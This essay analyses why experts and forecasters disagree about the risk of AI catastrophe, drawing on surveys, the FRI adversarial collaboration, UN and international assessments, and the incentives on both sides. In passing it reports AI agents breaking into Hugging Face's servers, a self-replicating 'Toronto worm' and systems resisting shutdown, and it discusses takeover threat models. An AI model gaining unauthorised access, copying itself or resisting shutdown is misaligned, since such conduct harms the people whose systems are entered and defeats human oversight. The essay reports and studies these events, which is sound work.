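Estimates of the risk can depend as much on who answers as on how the risk is defined. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending a Harvard event on AI and existential risk gave a median estimate of about 50 per cent before it began. The question was adapted from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which researchers gave a median of 5 per cent. People who attend such an event are presumably more worried than most, although the organisers had also changed the question slightly and AI had advanced since the survey. Averages also leave out people who decline to guess. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that when Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 Nordic researchers and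 experts, three mathematics professors put the risk by 2050 at 60 to 80 per cent, others called it low, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to estimate it.

Lists of famous people's estimates are the least reliable evidence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives 10 to 20 per cent for Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, while *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives about 50 per cent. Both figures come from Hinton, who has said that his own view is above 50 per cent but that he usually states a lower number because other experts are less worried. His public estimate therefore already reflects some of the opinions that a list would compare it with.

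In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill everyone at more than 10 per cent "within the next decade". A summary above the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to "this decade", and Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, changed it to "by 2030", about six years too early. Conditions also get lost. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) records that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 per cent within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. An unconditional forecast would also depend on how likely he thinks regulation or a slowdown is.

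Shendruk objects that no data support such numbers and that they make a wild claim sound authoritative. She is right that "10 per cent" here doesn't come from counting cases, as a doctor's 10 per cent does. It is still more informative than "possible", because listeners learn from it that the speaker would be surprised but not astonished, though the second digit of any such estimate means very little.

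### Why discussion changed so little

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether discussion would bring people who disagreed about the risk closer together, as it should if they disagreed because they had read different things. Its study, "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk", had 22 participants. The worried ones were all specialists in AI or other existential risks, and the sceptics were mostly superforecasters. They spent many hours reading and replying to each other's arguments, but the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that neither side moved substantially towards the other. The median worried participant put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12 per cent.

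FRI also asked the participants to find questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But FRI calculated that learning the answer to even one of the best questions would, on average, narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between the groups by only about one point.

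The wording was unclear here too. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's report asked whether the test meant copies that can restart one another or systems that can infiltrate secured private computing clusters, which is much harder. By the summer of 2026, the Toronto worm had done something like the first, but only on a weakly defended network, so a worried participant could consider the question answered while a sceptic could say the important part was still open.

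According to press coverage reposted by Ethical Psychology, a lack of information cannot explain the gap, because exposure to so much new material would then have had more effect. FRI found that the two sides had fairly similar expectations for the years up to 2030. They differed more about what would happen after that and about which assumptions to start from. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes and how rarely anything threatens all of humanity, and they wanted very strong evidence before abandoning that position. The worried group thought that building something more capable than people was already a good reason to expect trouble.

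Because the two sides start from such different probabilities, the same evidence can widen their disagreement. Suppose both accept that some incident is ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. The standard rule for updating probabilities then raises the sceptic's estimate from 0.12 per cent to about 1.2 per cent, and the worried expert's from 20 per cent to about 71 per cent. Both have updated correctly, but the gap between them has grown from about 20 percentage points to about 70.

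The two groups were closer about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 30 per cent chance that, within the next thousand years, AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the median worried participant gave 40 per cent. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted this result. Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about how soon things could go wrong and whether people will have time to adapt. The study was small, and FRI chose the participants because they disagreed, so it is better evidence of what committed opponents think than of what undecided researchers think.

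*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Only 21 per cent of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, though 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The survey also identified two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Unfamiliarity might explain why some machine-learning researchers are unworried, but it doesn't explain the views of FRI's sceptics, who remained unconvinced after studying the arguments at length. Lack of concern may also cause unfamiliarity, because people who already find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it.

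### Two international assessments

Governments have asked panels of scientists for a collective view. *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that systems were not yet capable enough for loss of control, but it came out in February, too early to take account of any of the year's break-ins.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) followed on 1 July, ten days before OpenAI's agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. The panel has 40 members from all regions. In its announcement, the United Nations (2026) said that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. According to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, the panel also found that there is no scientific guarantee that AI will remain under human control, and that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down.

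The absence of a guarantee does not imply that loss of control is likely, since science offers few guarantees about any complicated technology. The claim about resistance to shutdown needs qualifying, because clear instructions removed that resistance in Google DeepMind's experiments. The panel could have used the spring's tests of hacking and self-replication. OpenAI's agents had already been misbehaving in May and June, but the public did not know that yet. The panel's first full report is due in 2027 and can consider the whole episode.

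Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, led the first of these assessments and co-chairs the UN panel. Their broad agreement therefore comes from two connected groups, though each draws on many other scientists.

### Which claim each expert disputes

Bengio, Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Yet *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Bengio's estimate of the chance of catastrophe as 20 per cent and LeCun's as less than 0.01 per cent. Technical knowledge evidently does not settle the matter, so it is more useful to ask which of the five claims behind the concern each sceptic rejects.

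| Claim | Who disputes it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Systems will be able to take control | LeCun, Marcus | Language models lack something that general intelligence requires |
| Some will be inclined to | LeCun, Pinker, Thorstad | Intelligence brings no urge to dominate, and wanting some power is not wanting all of it |
| They will design much stronger successors | Thorstad | Nobody has justified the assumptions about growth |
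| People will not stop them in time | Narayanan and Kapoor | Known safeguards work, and warnings come early |
| People will be displaced | Narayanan and Kapoor | Organisations adopt AI slowly and keep people in charge |

LeCun argues that a system trained mainly to predict text cannot learn how the physical world works. By age four, a child has taken in at least as much raw data through the eyes as there is in the text used to train a large language model, and has learned from it what happens when a cup slides off a table. He thinks an intelligent machine needs an internal model of the world that lets it predict the results of its actions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks do well on problems that resemble their training examples but fail unpredictably on others. He wants to combine neural networks with explicit rules and symbols.

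LeCun has also argued mathematically that a language model's answers are less likely to be correct the longer they are. The model produces its answer one token at a time. If each token has a chance *e* of making the answer irreversibly wrong, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is 1 per cent, an answer of 100 tokens is right 37 per cent of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens is almost never right.

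LeCun's formula is correct, but it assumes that a model cannot recover from its mistakes. GPT-6.2 Astra used 73 million tokens in its median run against the simulated network Zero Energy and succeeded every time. With even one fatal error per million tokens, a run of that length would almost certainly have failed. Agents evidently notice many of their errors and try again, as the Toronto worm did. This refutes one of LeCun's arguments but leaves his point about the physical world largely intact, because a computer network consists of text and commands, which language models handle best.

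Many researchers share the doubt in some form. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers online from 1 to 9 October 2026. Of these, 52.4 per cent said that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, would need a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4 per cent thought present methods were enough, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. But 22.3 per cent thought such AI already existed. Nearly two-thirds found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. The poll came after the summer's break-ins, but it cannot show whether they changed anyone's mind without an earlier poll of the same people.

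The doubts of LeCun and Marcus are a stronger objection to some claims than to others. The models that broke into Hugging Face were language models, and they could run commands on 41 servers whether or not they were generally intelligent. Running power stations or replacing whole professions demands much more of the physical and practical understanding that LeCun says language models lack. His argument therefore offers little reassurance about unauthorised access, but more about displacement. It also applies only to present methods. LeCun left Meta to found a company that is trying to build an alternative, which would supply the missing understanding if it succeeds. Someone can also doubt that language models will become generally intelligent and still worry about them. Marcus signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

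Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell accept most of the chain of claims. They think very capable systems are possible, perhaps soon, and that such systems could acquire harmful goals or seek control as a means to other goals. All three still think people might prevent this. Russell wants machines that remain unsure what people want, and Bengio has founded a non-profit to develop AI that explains and predicts without acting as an agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts the same claims, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists his risk estimate as above 95 per cent. He differs from Bengio mainly on the fourth claim, because he thinks attempts to make superintelligent AI safe will almost certainly fail.

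### Who gains from alarm and who from calm

Sceptics often point out that AI companies benefit from frightening people. A warning that a product could overthrow humanity advertises the product's power. Strict rules may also favour large companies, which can afford to comply, over small competitors. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind accepts part of this charge. In an interview series published by Palisade Research, she invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

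Alarm also hurts the companies by inviting lawsuits, regulation and calls to stop work. Yeni Akit's *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı* reports that Anthropic planned to warn investors in its share sale that advanced AI could create "catastrophic or existential risks". Such a warning could deter buyers, but a company that discloses a danger in advance is also harder to sue over it later, so the warning is weak evidence of what its executives believe.

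Estimates from people who do not work for these companies are better evidence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives Amodei's estimate as 10 to 25 per cent. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, which probably underrepresented company researchers, the median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle half of answers ranged from 1 to 25 per cent. Many academics with nothing to sell therefore gave numbers similar to Amodei's, which makes it less likely that he is exaggerating to sell his product. They are not completely independent of him, however, since they hear the same warnings and their field gains prestige and funding when AI seems important.

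Worried people outside the companies have interests too. Safety organisations depend on donors who take the danger seriously. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety staff were overrepresented among them. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority of national security experts put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter limits on AI, supported the survey.

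Those who call for calm have at least as much at stake. Chip makers and cloud companies would lose sales in a slowdown, and investors in AI want few restrictions on it. LeCun's company competes for money and staff with the companies whose methods he criticises. Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work, sponsored Hanania's sceptical essay. None of this shows that money changed anyone's opinion, but a reader who discounts Amodei's warnings because of his shares should discount calls for calm in a similar way.

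Critics also ask why people who see a 10 per cent chance of extinction keep building the technology. Neel Nanda of DeepMind calls his own estimate of at least 10 per cent "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, but says he would leave if he did not believe his work reduced the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says that senior people at the companies see themselves as the good side and expect things to go worse if they stop. These beliefs are compatible with sincere fear, but they are also convenient for the people who hold them. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and puts the chance of extinction at about 50 per cent, says the companies exaggerate how far competition traps them and could stop on their own.
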